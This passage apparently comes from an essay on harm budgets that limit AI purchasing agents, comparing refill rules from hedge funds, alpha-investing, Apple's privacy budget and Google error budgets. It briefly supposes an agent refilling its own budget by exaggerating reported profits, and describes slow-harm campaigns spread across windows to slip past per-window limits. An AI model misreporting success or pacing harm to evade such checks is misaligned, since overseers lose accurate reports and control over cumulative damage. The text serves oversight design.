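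$$s_v + \sum_u B_u \le B_v$$

Here $B_v$ is the agent's own budget, $s_v$ is what it spends itself, and $B_u$ is what it gives to each child $u$. Since no agent can spend and give away more than it received, the total charges across the tree can't exceed the original budget. The same condition covers a hand-off, in which the agent's successor receives whatever is left.

### Closing one account and opening another

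A hedge fund manager whose fund has fallen below its high-water mark can sometimes avoid waiting for performance fees by starting a new fund, which has a new mark.

*The Economics of Hedge Funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang, 2012) models how the option to restart a fund affects risk-taking. The manager can restart when the fund has fallen to 80% of its high-water mark, but the new fund is a quarter smaller. At the high-water mark, a manager who can't restart invests 3.18 dollars in the risky strategy for every dollar in the fund. One permitted restart raises that to 3.61 dollars, and an unlimited number raises it to 4.08, so the first restart accounts for almost half of the increase. The manager takes more risk long before any restart happens, because a large loss no longer ends all future fees. These figures come from a calibrated model, not from the behaviour of real managers.

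When a hedge fund closes after losses, its investors lose the right to earn those losses back without paying a performance fee. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) covers nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016 and reports that managers were much more likely to close a fund after large losses than after large gains. The average contract set the fee at 19.0% of profits, but investors as a group paid 49.6% of their total profits in fees. Closures accounted for 5.4 percentage points of the difference. The study doesn't show how many of these managers opened new funds.

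Investors have resisted such resets. The Hedge Fund Journal's *AIMA Paper* reports that 97% of surveyed managers use a high-water mark, and that investors are less and less willing to accept terms that erase old losses after a set time. When Cerberus restructured two funds in 2009, it offered to let investors carry their old high-water marks into the new funds, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *What Happens to High Water Marks When Managers Restructure Hedge Funds?* Losses from one agent run could likewise count against the same owner's next run.

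### Earning a refill through success

Statisticians who test one hypothesis after another also have a budget for errors. Each test has a level, which is the chance that it reports an effect when there is none. Under a method called alpha-spending, a researcher starts with a total of, say, 5% and subtracts the level of each test. The chance of ever reporting a false effect is then at most 5%. But five tests at a level of 1% each use up the budget, and the researcher can't run any more.

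Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, let discoveries earn back some of the allowance. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, write the balance after test $j$ as

$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if the test finds nothing} \\[2ex] W_{j-1} + \omega & \text{if it reports an effect} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the level of the test and the reward $\omega$ is at most the overall error rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a common starting balance is 0.0475. A test at a level of 1% costs about 0.0101 if it finds nothing, and a discovery adds 0.05, enough for almost five more such tests.

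This refill changes what the limit guarantees. If $V$ is the number of false discoveries and $R$ is the number of all discoveries, alpha-investing with that starting balance ensures that

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R] + 1 - \alpha\big)$$

The inequality allows about five expected false discoveries if a researcher expects 100 discoveries, and about fifty if the researcher expects 1,000. If there are no real effects to find, every discovery is false, and the inequality keeps the expected number of false discoveries at or below 0.05, however many tests the researcher runs.

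For the purchasing agent, a similar rule would cap harm as a share of successful work. That might be right for late deliveries, since a firm that places more orders can tolerate more delays, but it would be wrong for injuries and other harms that profit can't repair. The rule also depends on accurate reports of success. A false discovery earns the same reward as a true one, and the method accounts for this because the researcher knows each test's error rate. Nobody knows how often an agent's reported profits are false, and an agent could refill its own budget by exaggerating them.

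Even when successes are measured honestly, a long run of them can build up enough budget to allow a burst of errors. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) calls this "piggybacking". In the paper's simulation, real effects were common in the first 1,000 tests and rare in the next 1,000. The standard method had built up so much allowance in the first half that false discoveries rose sharply after the change. When earned allowance lost 1% of its value at each step, the spike was much smaller and the method missed few additional effects. At that rate, about 37% of a reward remains after 100 steps.

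Ramdas and colleagues also describe "alpha-death", in which a long stretch without discoveries uses up nearly the whole balance and effectively ends testing for good. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this the biggest practical problem in applying such limits to anomaly detection and uses fading memory to avoid it.

Ramdas and colleagues propose that testing stop until the record of past discoveries has nearly faded, then restart with the original budget. If the record fades by 1% per step, the weight of one discovery takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its original value. A company could use the pause to find out why its budget ran out. Ramdas and colleagues also suggest a simpler reset every quarter or calendar year. Fading makes sense for a website's experiments, because old results matter less as the site changes, but the damage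 from a leaked customer file doesn't shrink as the record of it ages.

### Refills on a timer

Apple chose to refill a privacy budget daily. Its software added random noise to data about what people typed and looked up before sending the data to the company. A parameter $\epsilon$ limits what each record can reveal, because one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. Privacy losses from separate records add up, so the total matters too.

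Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the budget by examining the software. Each record had an $\epsilon$ of 1 or 2, but the permitted daily total for four applications was 16:

$$2 \times 2 + 1 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 16$$

The terms cover new words, links into apps, searches and emoji. An $\epsilon$ of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an $\epsilon$ of 16 allows a factor of almost nine million. Because the budget of 16 refilled every day, the permitted total reached 480 after 30 days and could keep growing without limit.

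Unused budget also rolled over. In Tang and colleagues' example, a person types no emoji for 20 days and then types 20, two in each of ten languages. Although the normal allowance is one record a day, the computer sends ten records in its next report and the other ten in the report after that.

These totals are the worst case the system allowed. The links feature didn't yet work on Macs, so the actual daily figure there was at most 6. Apple also removed user identifiers from the reports, but Tang and colleagues leave open how much that helps. Their objection to unlimited refills still holds, because refilling the budget doesn't make earlier disclosures private again. They also object that Apple could change the rate without telling anyone. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29.

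Google's error budgets suit timed refills better. An online service might promise to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, which allows 1,000 errors per million. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, counts errors over the preceding four weeks. If the service exceeds its budget, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so this stops the riskiest work while customers keep using the service.

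Suppose a service receives a million requests every four weeks and ordinarily fails 500 of them. An outage on 1 March adds 600 errors, bringing the total to 1,100. The team has to wait until 29 March, when the outage drops out of the four-week window. If the budget instead reset each calendar month, an outage on 31 March would stop counting the next day.

Besides the timer, the policy requires the team to investigate any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget and to fix the cause. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. Under the thresholds Google Cloud describes, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause. Google Cloud (2018) still calls a freeze "a drastic step" and a last resort, and suggests first moving some of the developers' time from new features to reliability.

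### Stopped work and patient harm

The best argument for refilling is that a spent budget also stops useful work. In the simulation of 50 purchasing agents, routine orders had to wait for a refill even after the rush of orders was over. If the budget never refilled, the owner could restart work only by raising the limit or switching it off. No study here measures how often owners do that, but Ramdas and colleagues expect companies to reject a rule that ends all testing permanently.

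A budget that refills in every time window can let slow harm through, because the harm in each window stays within the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a campaign that spread costly actions over three windows, and 72% of it got through when the budget reset in each window. They note that short windows limit bursts and longer windows limit campaigns, which suggests adding a second limit over a longer period.

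In their test, however, a single limit across all three windows, set at one and a half times the limit for one, was either "an outage or a no-op". This may be because routine orders typically used about 85% of each window's $250,000 budget, or about $637,500 over three windows. Those orders alone would have used up the combined limit of $375,000 before the end of the second window. A limit large enough for routine orders would have left more room for the campaign.

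A limit over a longer period works better when ordinary work uses little of the short-period limit. Suppose the purchasing agent may lose 10,000 dollars a week but ordinarily loses 1,500, or 78,000 in 52 weeks. A yearly limit of 100,000 dollars would cover those losses and allow at most 22,000 dollars of additional harm, while the weekly limit alone would allow up to 442,000.

A person can restart work by approving individual actions, without refilling the whole budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, each approval creates a separate, recorded allowance and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged, so later readers can see who accepted the extra risk. With at most 50 approvals per window, 93% of work after the rush could proceed, and the approved actions added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the firm's limit.

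That result is encouraging about the amount of work but is little evidence of safety. The simulation counted a breach only when unapproved losses exceeded the limit, so approved orders could not cause one. A tired reviewer could approve 50 bad orders as easily as 50 good ones. The cap on approvals matters because it limits the damage from careless review and from an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests.

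### Harms that heal and harms that do not

A rolling window suits harms that the firm can recover from, provided the window is as long as the recovery. With a budget of 10,000 dollars and a seven-day window, unrecovered losses stay within 10,000 dollars if the firm can make up that amount in a week, but they can reach 40,000 dollars if recovery takes four weeks. The rule also suits failed requests, late deliveries and temporary shortages. Refilling after gains can work for purely financial losses if someone other than the agent confirms the gains and old gains eventually stop counting.

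For harms that don't heal, such as deaths, leaked private data and records that nobody can restore, time alone should never refill the budget. The firm needs a limit for the agent's whole period of service and has to divide it among episodes. If it doesn't know how many episodes there will be, it can borrow from alpha-spending and give episode $k$ a share of

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

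These shares never add up to more than $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first episode may have a 2.5% chance of disaster, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. The budget never runs out, but it soon becomes too small for anything except very safe work.

A person may still decide that more work is worth more risk. The refill request should show the total risk since the agent entered service as well as the size of the next refill. A reviewer who sees only another 1% each time could keep approving refills without noticing how large the total has become.
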